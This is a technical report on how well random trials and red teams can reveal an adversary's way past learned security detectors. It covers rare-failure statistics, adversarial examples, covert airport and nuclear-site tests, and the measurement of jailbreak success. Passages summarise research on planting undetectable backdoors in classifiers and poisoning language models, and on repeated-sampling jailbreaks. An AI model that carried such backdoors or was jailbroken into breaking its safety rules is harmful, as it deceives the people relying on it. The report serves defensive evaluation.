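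The assessment plan separates standard trials from attempts to beat the system. The baseline grid has 33 trials, 11 each of walks, runs and sphere drags. Eleven trials without a missed detection support a detection probability of only about 0.76 at 95% confidence, but Russell states that the baseline is meant to show that the equipment works, and that a more rigorous performance test would need 30 trials or more.

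DMA's developers are among the specialists who then devise their own ways across. The plan allows for several rounds of ideas and tests, and Russell scheduled a further round with other agencies for March or April 2026. He lists the NRC's specialists as essential and would also like adversary teams from the Departments of Energy and Defense. If travel money ran short, outsiders could suggest attacks by video conference, and Sandia's staff would carry them out.

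So the plan includes inputs that people choose with knowledge of the algorithm, which goes well beyond a list of standard tactics. But people have to think of each input and then carry it out in a field. The plan has no step in which a computer runs the algorithm on large numbers of simulated intrusions to find the ones it misses. The plan also covers only ground intruders and one set of sensors, and it postpones assessing the software's cybersecurity until Sandia has rewritten the code.

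Russell expects the combination of sensors to help because one sensor may cover the weakness of another that works on a different principle. DMA may then catch an intruder whom a single sensor would miss, which limits how much an adversary can gain by choosing his input with one sensor in mind. But all the sensors feed one algorithm, and an error there could cancel the benefit of having several. The plan addresses this by tracing each miss to either a sensor or the algorithm.

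If the developers change the software in response to a miss, the plan calls for another set of baseline tests to check that detection and nuisance alarms haven't got worse. Those tests would catch a serious loss of performance. But the revised algorithm may miss inputs that the old one detected, and 33 standard trials are unlikely to find them. The attack teams would need to try again, with new inputs as well as the ones that worked before.

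In April 2026, Horowitz presented work on a topical report for DMA. A topical report lets the NRC review a technology once, so that individual plants can then cite the result. A weakness that the reviewers missed could appear at every plant that relied on the approval.

The public may learn little about the outcome. In the field, testers are to record attempts as Test 1, Test 2 and so on, each marked detected or not detected. Russell expects that tally to be unclassified, while a description of what the testers did may be classified. If the tally showed 3 misses in 40 attempts, the 92.5% detection rate would depend on which ideas the team tried and how often it repeated the ones that worked. It would not be an estimate of how DMA performs against typical intruders, or against one who could repeat a successful attempt.

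## Can random trials ever sample the inputs an adversary would pick?

A computer could run a detector such as DMA on millions of randomly drawn simulated intrusions, but these trials will reveal a failure only if the inputs that cause it are reasonably likely under the test distribution. The inputs an adversary would pick may have a tiny or even zero probability under that distribution.

### How many trials it takes to see one failure

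The failure set consists of all the inputs that the detector misses. Suppose it has probability m under the test distribution, so that each random trial has a chance m of landing in it. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all land outside it is

(1 − m)^n.

A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this to be no more than 0.05. For small m it is close to e^(−mn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the tester needs

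n ≈ 3/m.

When m is 0.1, the rule gives 30 trials, close to the 29 in the IAEA's table, which comes from the same calculation. When m is one in a million, the rule gives three million trials, which would take field testers nearly six years at one crossing a minute, day and night. At that value of m, a standard run of 30 crossings has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of showing a failure.

If guards assess every alarm correctly, this detector has an average-case detection probability of 0.999999. An adversary who can produce an input in the failure set faces a detection probability of zero.

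A computer can easily run three million trials, so simulation can find failures this rare if the simulated distribution includes them. Russell's baseline grid for DMA has ten-metre spacing and gives probability zero to a crossing at 15 metres, so repeating it would never reveal a miss there.

A distribution can also be wrong in a detail that nobody thought important. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of an image classifier on photographs with heavy random noise. The classifier classified 57% of them correctly when the researchers added the noise in the computer's memory, but only 10% of the published versions of the same noisy photographs, which had been through JPEG compression. A person can hardly see the effect of the compression. A simulation that left out the compression in a site's video link might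 mislead in the same way.

### Why a rare failure can be close by

Even when the probability of failure is one in a million, a picture that the detector gets wrong can be very close to one it gets right. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. The detector divides this space into "person" and "background".

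Suppose that the boundary between the two is flat, and take a picture of an intruder that lies on the "person" side at distance d from it. The tester adds noise, changing each number by an independent random amount from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s, however many dimensions there are. The noisy picture therefore crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−d/s), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number falls below x. Setting this equal to m and solving for d gives

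d = s × |Φ⁻¹(m)|.

For m at one in a million, d is 4.75s. The noise is much longer, typically s × √150,528, or about 388s, because every dimension adds to its length. The nearest failure is therefore about 82 times closer to the original picture than the noisy test pictures are. A change just large enough to reach it, spread evenly over the picture, would alter each number by about 0.012s. The random noise is far larger, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary and so brings the picture no closer to failure.

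Making the detector more reliable under noise moves the boundary only a little. At an error rate of one in a billion, d is 6.0s instead of 4.75s, and a tester would need three billion trials to have a good chance of seeing a failure.

The effect depends on the number of dimensions. In an example from Ford and colleagues, with s at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. For small colour pictures made up of 3,072 numbers, typical noise has length 5.54, so the error is more than 20 times closer. If the input had only three numbers, typical noise would have length 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. The input to a microwave link is essentially one number, so random variation tests it about as severely as a chosen change of the same size. The input to a camera with a trained model is many numbers, so random variation tests it far less severely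 than a chosen change of the same size.

### Random and chosen changes

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared how far a picture must move in a random direction before the classifier's answer changes with how far it must move in the direction that changes the answer soonest. If the picture has D numbers and the classifier's boundary is flat, the random distance is about √D times longer. They proved that roughly the same holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, obtained the same √D scaling for two common kinds of noise.

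An adversary rarely controls everything in the picture, and the 2016 theorem also covers partial control. If he can change the picture only along k randomly selected directions out of D, he needs a change about √(D/k) times as large as the smallest one that would work with full control. With 1% of the directions, the change must be about 10 times as large. A purely random change to the 224 by 224 picture must be about 388 times as large. Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four combinations of network and picture set, using 1,000 pictures for each. On average, the measured distances were within 10% of the prediction, even when the search covered only 1% of the dimensions.

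The implications for an intruder in a field are less clear. He can't set the picture's pixel values, and the changes he can make to it are not a random selection of directions. They may push the picture towards the boundary more or less than random changes would.

The intruder also doesn't need to keep the change small. Researchers study small changes because a slightly altered picture of a person still clearly shows a person, so any change in the answer must be an error. But an intruder is a person however different he looks from the testers, so he could also use failures far from the test inputs.

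Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give some reason to think that physical limits help the defender. They trained networks on practically unlimited data from an artificial visual problem with a known boundary between the classes. Ordinary tests found errors close to that boundary, on pictures that people also find hard, while a deliberate search found errors almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes. When they restricted the search to pictures that the problem could really produce, it found 90% fewer errors.

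If real detectors behave like this, an intruder who can produce only natural scenes will have far fewer failures to choose from, though probably still some. The other finding means the misses in a random test are a poor guide to where a deliberate search would find more.

### What errors under noise reveal

Ford and colleagues argue that random tests are more informative than all this suggests. A tester who measures the error rate under noise can use the formula for d to estimate how far away the nearest error is. To check this on real networks, they found the noise level at which a classifier got 1% of the noisy copies of a picture wrong. They then used optimisation to search for the error nearest to the original picture. For most pictures, that error was about as far away as a flat boundary would imply.

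They also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which makes no assumption about the boundary. If a model's error rate under noise is m, and m is below one half, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within s × |Φ⁻¹(m)| of an error. So if a detector makes any errors under noise, the theorem proves, without any search, that most of the noisy pictures are close to a failure.

Testing with noise therefore takes little effort and can reveal signs that a defence is weak. Ford and colleagues looked at several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective against chosen changes. None improved accuracy under noise either, so a noise test would have raised doubts about them much earlier.

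The argument is much weaker as evidence that a detector is safe. The theorem gives a maximum distance to the nearest error, and the real distance can be much smaller. The theorem also covers the noisy pictures, not the clean one they came from. For the clean picture, the estimate assumes that the boundary is nearly flat. In one example, the classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The flat-boundary formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at distance 0.246, and a search for that error found one at 0.189. But a search for any error found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

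Accuracy under random noise can also fail completely to predict how well a model resists small chosen changes. One model for recognising handwritten digits, trained to resist such changes, got 78% of digits right under a certain level of noise, while an ordinary model got 97%. Ranking the two by these scores would put the ordinary model first, although it is easier to fool with small chosen changes.

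Suppose three million noisy copies of a picture produce no miss. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that m is below about one in a million. If the boundary is flat, the nearest failure is at least 4.75s away. Even with that favourable assumption, the trials rule out misses only for changes up to about 1/82 of the length of the noise. They provide no information about an intruder who crosses in a way unlike anything in the original picture.

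### Finding rare failures faster

Measuring m takes many more trials than seeing one failure. An estimate based on k failures has a relative error of about 1/√k, so a tester who wants 10% error needs about 100 failures, which takes about 100/m trials. If m is one in 100,000, that is ten million trials. Statisticians have two well-established ways to reduce the number of trials.

The first is importance sampling. As Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) describe it in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, the tester samples from a different distribution in which failures are common, estimates the failure rate there, and weights the result to get the rate under the original distribution. Suppose the failure set has probability one in a million and the tester finds a distribution in which half the draws land in it. Failures are then 500,000 times as common as in the original distribution, so each one counts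 as 1/500,000 of a failure. If 500 of 1,000 draws fail, the weighted count is 0.001 failures in 1,000 draws, or one in a million.

To choose that distribution, the tester must already know roughly where the failures are. A method that adjusts its distribution as it runs can settle on some failure regions and miss others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example with three such regions, where an existing method missed the third and gave a biased estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a related problem. If the new distribution reaches a region only occasionally, the few draws that land there carry enormous weights and can make the estimate useless.

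Missing a small region has little effect on an estimated average. If the region holds a tenth of the failure probability, the estimate of m is a tenth too low. But an adversary needs only one region, and it could be the one the estimate missed.

The second method, multilevel splitting, starts from the test distribution and moves towards failures in stages. It needs a score for how close the detector came to a miss, such as the gap between the model's confidence in "person" and in "background". The tester draws, say, 10,000 inputs and keeps the 1,000 that came closest. The tester then copies these to make 10,000 again and changes each copy at random, rejecting any change that would leave it further from a miss than all 1,000 kept inputs. The tester keeps the closest tenth of the new set and repeats the process. Each round narrows the search to a set of inputs with about a tenth of the previous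 set's probability, so a failure with a probability of one in a million turns up after about six rounds. Multiplying the fractions kept gives the estimate of m.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, tried splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already established that the network could violate 172 of 500 stated properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed eight, even with ten billion draws for each property. By the 3/m rule, each of those eight violations probably occurs in fewer than about three in ten billion draws. A typical run took three seconds with splitting and about three minutes with plain sampling.

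Splitting depends on the score changing gradually as the inputs approach a failure. It is no better than plain sampling at finding an isolated failure whose neighbours all score normally.

### The tester still chooses the distribution

Both methods estimate the same m that plain sampling would eventually give, and m depends on a distribution the tester chose. Webb and colleagues concede that when there is an effective adversary, an assessor may care more about the nearest failure than about how common failures are. They add that the failures may have probability zero under the chosen distribution, so the estimate would also be zero.

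Recent work has made the estimates cheaper without removing this dependence. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, replace the hand-written score in splitting with one based on a model's internal representation of each input. They put the cost of measuring a probability of one in 100,000 at about 100,000 samples, instead of ten million. They then estimate how often the users of a language model get it to break its safety rules, which people in the field call a jailbreak. Their formula is

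P(jailbreak) ≈ η × P(jailbreak, given an attacker),

where η is the share of users who are attackers. In their data, attackers succeeded between 5% and 25% of the time. With a success rate of 20%, the formula gives 0.0002 if one user in a thousand is an attacker and 0.02 if one in ten is. The researchers set η themselves, and openly describe it as a scaling factor and not a model of how users behave. Any one attacker succeeds 20% of the time in both cases. The method also needed new calibration data for a different style of attack. With the old calibration, its estimate was off by about 42%, against 3% with the new.

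The testers' mix of approaches affects a sensor's average detection probability in the same way.

Other new estimators for language models deal with a different source of randomness, the model's own outputs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample a model's possible outputs and keep shifting effort towards unfinished ones that seem likely to end in the failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's random continuations go wrong. That estimate would be useful once someone has picked a prompt, but it doesn't account for how the prompt is picked.

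A tester could also try to choose the distribution as an adversary would. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for the distribution of small changes under which a classifier does worst. They prove that if the search can consider any distribution, the result equals the worst case, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single failing input. With a restricted family of distributions, the result lies between the worst case and the result for a fixed distribution such as uniform noise. One classifier stayed correct 97% of the time under uniform noise, 76% under the worst noise the search found, and never against the strongest attack.

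The average is still a reasonable measure for things that really are random. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) give the example of medical images with noise from the scanner. A model that withstands 95% of such noise overall may be safer for patients than one that is immune to any noise on 80% of images but often wrong on the rest. Wind, rain and camera noise at a perimeter are similar. However, Wang, Webb and Rainforth stress that such an average is "not a replacement for adversarial risk".

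### Failures that no efficient test reveals

With enough random trials, a tester will see any failure whose probability is above zero. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cleverer test can't always find such failures sooner if the person who trained the model is dishonest and certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

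In the paper's setting, a customer pays a contractor to train a classifier, and the contractor keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input to get the answer they want. To anyone without the key, the classifier appears normal. The paper proves two versions of this result, which differ in how much the customer can examine.

In the first version, the customer can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the model. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. This version applies to any classifier. Seeing doctored inputs also doesn't let the customer make a new one.

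The second version lets the customer inspect everything, including the model's internal numbers and the training data. This gives the contractor a stronger guarantee, but the paper proves it only for two fairly simple training methods. One uses random Fourier features, and its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other uses a neural network with a single hidden layer, and its proof assumes that it is hard to find a fully connected group hidden in a random network. In both cases the contractor must control the random numbers used in training. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

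The altered classifier is about as accurate as the original on ordinary inputs, so an acceptance test would give both the same average-case detection probability. The doctored inputs make up a vanishingly small share of the test distribution. The result also limits robustness tests. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers and someone could plant an undetectable failure in the method, no efficient test could tell a robust classifier from one the key-holder could fool on every input.

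The theorem does not imply that an honestly trained detector contains failures of this kind. It also concerns slight changes to the numbers that reach the model, which an intruder in front of a camera might be unable to produce. For a nuclear site, it is mainly a reason to control who trains the detector, because testing the finished product can't rule out a planted failure. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest customers could supply the random numbers for training and have the contractor prove it followed the agreed procedure. That would take considerably more computing than the training alone. Adding random noise to each input before the model processes it can also neutralise a planted failure, but only if the customer knows how large the doctored changes can be.

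The threat is narrower when the attacker never touches the training process and only slips some mislabelled examples into the data, as in many attacks. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a failure planted only through the labels can't have the same cryptographic protection. If training on labelled examples installs the attacker's secret rule in the model, then the training procedure has learned that rule from the examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

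Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn.

The proof assumes that the defender already has a representative set of correctly labelled inputs that trigger the failure. Kaneko notes that full access to the model does not by itself provide these inputs, and that an attacker can make them rare. In practice, they come from red teams or from analysis of past incidents.

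## What does a red-team finding prove, and what does a failure to find one prove?

A red team is a group of testers who search for inputs or tactics that defeat a system. If they find one that works repeatedly, they have shown that its detection probability is low, but not how likely an adversary is to find it. If they find nothing, the result means little unless they state how long they searched, what access they had and how skilled they were.

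A single miss is weak evidence, since a sensor with a P_D of 0.95 misses one crossing in twenty and a team that tries many ideas will sometimes get lucky. So the team repeats the crossing that worked. If ten fresh attempts all get past the sensor, its detection probability for that approach is below 0.26 at 95% confidence, however well it performs against other approaches.

Suppose a team tries 40 different ideas and none of them works. If each idea had the same independent chance of working, that chance is below about 7% at 95% confidence. But if the chance is close to 7%, an equally inventive adversary who tried 40 other ideas would have about a 95% chance of finding one that worked. An adversary with a copy of the detector to practise on might need to try far fewer ideas.

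A way past the detector is more worrying if beginners found it, and a failure to find one is more reassuring if experts did the searching.

### Covert tests at American airports

In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got potential weapons past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. The TSA classifies the official results as Secret.

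In *TSA*, his testimony to Congress as the department's inspector general, Roth (2015) couldn't give the counts, but he described the design of what was almost certainly the same round of tests. His auditors ran them at eight airports of different sizes, though Fortune (2015) and other outlets had reported "dozens". The results were consistent across the airports, and the failures involved technology, procedures and human error.

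Three detections in 70 tests is 4.3%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 12%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in tests by the same auditors using the same mix of methods. It doesn't apply to ordinary passengers, because someone who has forgotten a pocketknife in a bag isn't trying to hide it, and screeners probably find a larger share of such items. It doesn't apply to terrorists either, because they would choose their own methods and could be better or worse prepared than the auditors.

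The interval may be too narrow even for the auditors. If they had used seven methods ten times each, the result would depend mostly on which seven they chose, and a different seven might have given a very different count. The public accounts don't break the 70 tests down by method.

Roth told Congress that the auditors who tested the screeners were "without any special knowledge or training", which weakens the objection that government testers know much more than real attackers. Their office had been running covert tests of airport security since at least 2011, so they weren't quite ordinary travellers. But their lack of training makes the finding more worrying, because it suggests that effective methods are easy to think of.

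The choice of testers can also change the score. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that screeners in the TSA's own covert tests were much better at detecting prohibited items when TSA staff from local airports ran the tests than when outside contractors did. Perhaps the screeners recognised the local staff, or the local staff set easier tests.

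### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC tests whole nuclear sites with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary team attacks with simulated weapons. The site's normal guards stay on duty while a second group of guards defends against the mock attack. Under the rules in effect in 2025, the NRC carried out this inspection at each site every three years, with two exercises per inspection.

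The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 18 inspections in 2025, one of them at a fuel facility. The inspections included 33 exercises, after three others were cancelled. The NRC rated 30 exercises effective, two ineffective and one marginal. A marginal rating means that the guards prevented the loss of a complete set of vital equipment but not the loss of part of it. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC rated eight exercises ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

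Thirty out of 33 is 91%, with a 95% interval from about 76% to 98%. This isn't a detection probability, because a mock attack can fail even if the sensors miss it, such as when a guard happens to see the attackers. It also isn't a success rate against typical attackers, because inspectors tour the site, study its defences and run tabletop drills before they write scenarios aimed at its possible weaknesses. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command help them.

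That makes the exercises much more demanding than standard trials. However, according to an NRC staff paper, the plant receives the attack plan beforehand so that it can prepare the exercise. It then has about two weeks to challenge anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The staff still consider the exercises useful because the exercises continue to reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't see in written plans.

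Edwin Lyman, of the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, is a long-standing critic of the NRC's security policy. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recalls that 27 of the 57 plants tested under an earlier programme had failed by 1998, even though they strengthened their security before the tests. He accepts that plants have improved significantly since then, but says about 5% to 10% still fail each year. The NRC's recent counts roughly match that. The old and new failure rates aren't directly comparable, because the NRC increased the size of the assumed attacking force after 2001.

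Lyman mainly objects to the NRC's plans for the exercises. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that in April 2026 the agency's commissioners approved a larger role for plants in writing the scenarios. They also decided that the NRC should describe outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC is to observe a single exercise that the plant runs itself. Lyman called this a "stage-managed event" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026).

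The NRC responds that it keeps the authority to review and approve scenarios under the revised process, and that the process makes better use of the plants' resources. The staff's proposals would cut annual inspection time for the exercises from 287 hours to between 149 and 170, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

The staff paper gives some support to Lyman's concern. It lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest in NRC-led exercises: an independent mock adversary team, standardised equipment, and scenarios that the NRC writes. None of them applies when the NRC watches a plant's own exercise. Plant staff know their site best and could design a harder attack than an outsider, but they have little incentive to. Unless the NRC replaces those safeguards, a clean result under the new system will be weaker evidence than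 one from 2025.

### Can a red team stand in for attackers?

Using red-team results to estimate how often real attackers would succeed treats the teams as a random sample of attackers, but it isn't clear from what population. Successful attacks on nuclear plants are too rare to provide one, and the design basis threat defines capabilities rather than a group of people with known habits.

Even dozens of exercises can be a small sample, because they can reflect the habits of only a few groups of attackers working from scenarios by NRC inspectors. Two organisations manage the mock adversary teams for NRC-led exercises at power plants. One is the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and the other is a partnership of two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra.

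Suppose one team in five would think of a method that always works, and the other four never would. If a single team makes 40 attempts, there is an 80% chance that it reports no successes. An analyst who treats those attempts as independent would then conclude that the chance of success is below about 7%, even though 20% of teams could succeed on every attempt.

If the analyst counts teams instead of attempts, one unsuccessful team shows only that the share of teams able to succeed is below 95%, at 95% confidence. Ten unsuccessful teams lower the limit to 26%, and 29 lower it to about 10%. The limits hold only if the teams are independent, and teams that trained together or read the same manuals may all overlook the same method.

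Even 29 independent teams would represent only attackers like themselves. People who have found a way in are also more likely to attack than people who haven't, so real attackers may be considerably more dangerous than the average member of whatever population the teams represent.

### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers who test language models have a similar problem with attack success rates, which they often use to compare models or attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons are meaningless. In their view, a success rate estimates a definite quantity only if the testers specify what counts as a success, how the attackers' goals are distributed, and what resources and information the attackers have.

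The number of tries per goal can make a very large difference. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of goals and an older one on 31%. But the new method generated 392 responses for each goal and in effect counted the best, while the older one got a single response. A request that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

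Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending one model 160 plain requests, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best specialised attack on the same model, though the two studies used different systems to judge success.

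An intruder at a perimeter usually gets one try, because the guards will catch him if it fails, so the relevant figure is the success rate for a single attempt. If he can practise on a copy of the detector first, the relevant figure is closer to the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

Errors in judging success can also distort a comparison. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

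T × a + F × (1 − a),

where T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models that attackers defeat exactly half the time. With T at 0.76 and F at 0.16, the first model's measured rate is 46%. With T at 0.90 and F at 0.30, the second model's is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the second looks much less safe.

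Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red teaming that looks only for examples of failure. Byrum and colleagues mention a similar use at nuclear sites, where red teams can propose attack scenarios for analysts to simulate. Neither use requires the team to be a representative sample of attackers.

### Estimating what the search missed

A search that finds several flaws also provides some information about those it has missed. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate, which he credited to Alan Turing, of the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet:

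U ≈ f₁ / n.

Here n is the number of observations so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, we can remove each observation in turn and check whether its kind would be new compared with all the others. It would be new for exactly f₁ of the n observations.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the Good-Turing estimate to fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of computer-generated inputs and checks for errors. The estimate could also be applied to simulated intrusions. If a detector's misses in 1,000 simulated intrusions fall into 12 kinds, four of which occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next simulated intrusion will reveal a new kind of miss is 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

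If the detector missed nothing, counting kinds of miss would give an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic. Böhme instead counts every distinct behaviour of the program, such as each path through its code. An error would be a new behaviour, so the chance of seeing any new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of seeing an error. Böhme tested the estimate on six programs with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found its bias reasonably low. It's less obvious what should count as a distinct behaviour in a neural network.

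Software testers call the chance of an error that remains after testing the residual risk. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme limits estimates of this risk to flaws that the fuzzer can reach and to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. For instance, if a fuzzer for phone apps can't simulate a low battery, its estimate excludes any flaw that appears only when the battery is low.

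The estimate also depends on whose inputs the tester has sampled. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the formula to reports from users instead of a fuzzer. Users may meet a flaw every day that a fuzzer almost never triggers, so the two sources can give very different estimates for the same program. In their simulation of 20 equally common flaws, samples of 25 reports gave an average estimate of 0.293, against a true average of 0.277. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, and it was below the true value in 47% of those samples.

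An adversary chooses inputs differently from a fuzzer or a typical user. He learns from each attempt, so his chance of finding a particular flaw can rise as he searches. Some fuzzers also learn, and Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, developed estimators that correct for this. The correction is useful if the tester can search the way the adversary does.

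The adversary can also make far more attempts than the tester. If the residual risk is one in 100 million per input, an adversary who runs a billion inputs with the same fuzzer can expect about ten successes. An intruder in a field can't make a billion attempts there, but he might be able to run them on a copy of the detector.

A more recent method, from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), lets a tester check after every trial the upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and stop when that limit is low enough. On records of about 5,000 sessions in which AI agents wrote software, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance was below 10%.

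The method can allow for a difference between testing and real use if the tester knows how much more likely each input is in use than in testing, and if that ratio never exceeds some number B. The chance of an unseen failure in use is then at most B times the chance in testing. If testing shows that the chance is at most 0.4%, a B of 250 raises the limit to 100%, so the tester has learned nothing about real use. If an adversary always uses one input that has a one-in-a-million probability under the test distribution, B is at least a million.

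Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, because past trials then provide no information about future ones. They also point out that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if a failure too rare to show up in testing could do unlimited damage.

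## How far apart are average and worst-case results for learned detectors?

One standard image classifier labels 95% of its test pictures correctly, but its worst-case accuracy is 0% when an attacker can make small, well-chosen changes to each picture. Such models aren't used for perimeter security, but they are easy to study because researchers can run them on several versions of the same pictures and compare the scores.

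### Three accuracies

The most common score is accuracy on a random test split. Developers collect labelled pictures, set some aside at random, train the model on the rest and count how many of the reserved pictures it gets right. Both sets come from the same collection, so the score estimates how often the model will be right about more pictures from that source. Similarly, thirty test crossings of a perimeter estimate the detection probability for crossings like the ones the testers made.

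Accuracy under natural corruption is measured on the same held-out images, with fog, blur, noise or other damage added at several strengths. The score is usually an average over all types and strengths. It estimates how the model would do in a mix of bad conditions chosen by the people who built the test.

Accuracy under chosen perturbation requires a search. For each picture, a program looks for a change that makes the model answer wrongly, within a limit on the size of the change. The picture counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly and the program finds no such change. With an ideal search, the score would be

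A = Pr(the model is right about x + δ for every allowed change δ),

where x is a picture drawn at random from the test set. Real searches can miss things, so apart from sampling error the measured score is an upper limit on A. A mathematical proof, where one is feasible, gives a lower limit. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, draw this distinction, and they cite a German standard that treats resistance to deliberate attack and resistance to corrupted data as separate properties.

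Even a perfectly measured A is only partly a worst case, because it takes the worst change to each picture but then averages over the pictures. Suppose A is 67%. On the other third of the pictures, the model is wrong either from the start or after some allowed change. An adversary who could choose both the picture and the change would choose one of those pictures every time, so the model's worst-case accuracy would be zero.

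Classifying is also a different task from detecting. A classifier makes an error if it labels a cat as a dog, but a perimeter detector misses an intruder only if it labels a person as background. Classifier scores can show how much the choice of test matters, but they can't be used to estimate the P_D of a particular camera.

### The same models on all three tests

*RobustBench*, a public comparison of image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists all three scores for a few models. Its picture sets include CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in a thousand. Each picture consists of numbers from 0 to 255. The search may change every number by up to 8 in CIFAR-10 and up to 4 in ImageNet, which a person would usually not notice. The models listed under the names Rebuffi, Addepalli and Salman were specially trained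 to resist chosen changes.

| Model | Pictures | Random test split | Natural corruption | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 82.8% | 66.6% |
| Addepalli, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 80.1% | 57.8% |
| Ordinary training | ImageNet | 76.5% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| Salman, 2020 | ImageNet | 68.5% | 36.1% | 38.1% |

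On CIFAR-10, the ordinary model's accuracy falls by 21 percentage points under natural corruption and to zero under chosen changes. The Rebuffi model's accuracy falls by 9 points under corruption and 26 under chosen changes, so training can close much of the gap. The highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under chosen changes rose from 59.5% for the best 2019 model to 73.7% for a 2024 model. On ImageNet the highest is 59.7%, with changes half as large. An attacker can still defeat these models on more than a quarter of the pictures.

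The Salman model does slightly better against changes chosen by an adversary than under natural corruption. This is possible because the adversary has to keep each change within a small limit, while fog or blur can alter a picture much more. A camera outdoors could therefore meet conditions that are harder for the model than the worst case within that limit.

Fog is the clearest example. Croce and colleagues ran four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest fog in the test. The ordinary model got 74% right, while three models trained to resist attack got 39%, 31% and 22%. Those three score between 49% and 60% when an attacker chooses the changes to the pictures, and the ordinary model scores zero. The training also helps on average across all types of corruption. But a site that bought one of these models for its resistance to attack might have made things easier for an intruder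 who can wait for fog.

The size limit also affects chosen and random changes very differently. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang and colleagues tested one ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with three limits, counting only the pictures that it got right to begin with:

| Largest change to each number | Still right after random changes | Still right after chosen changes |
|---|---|---|
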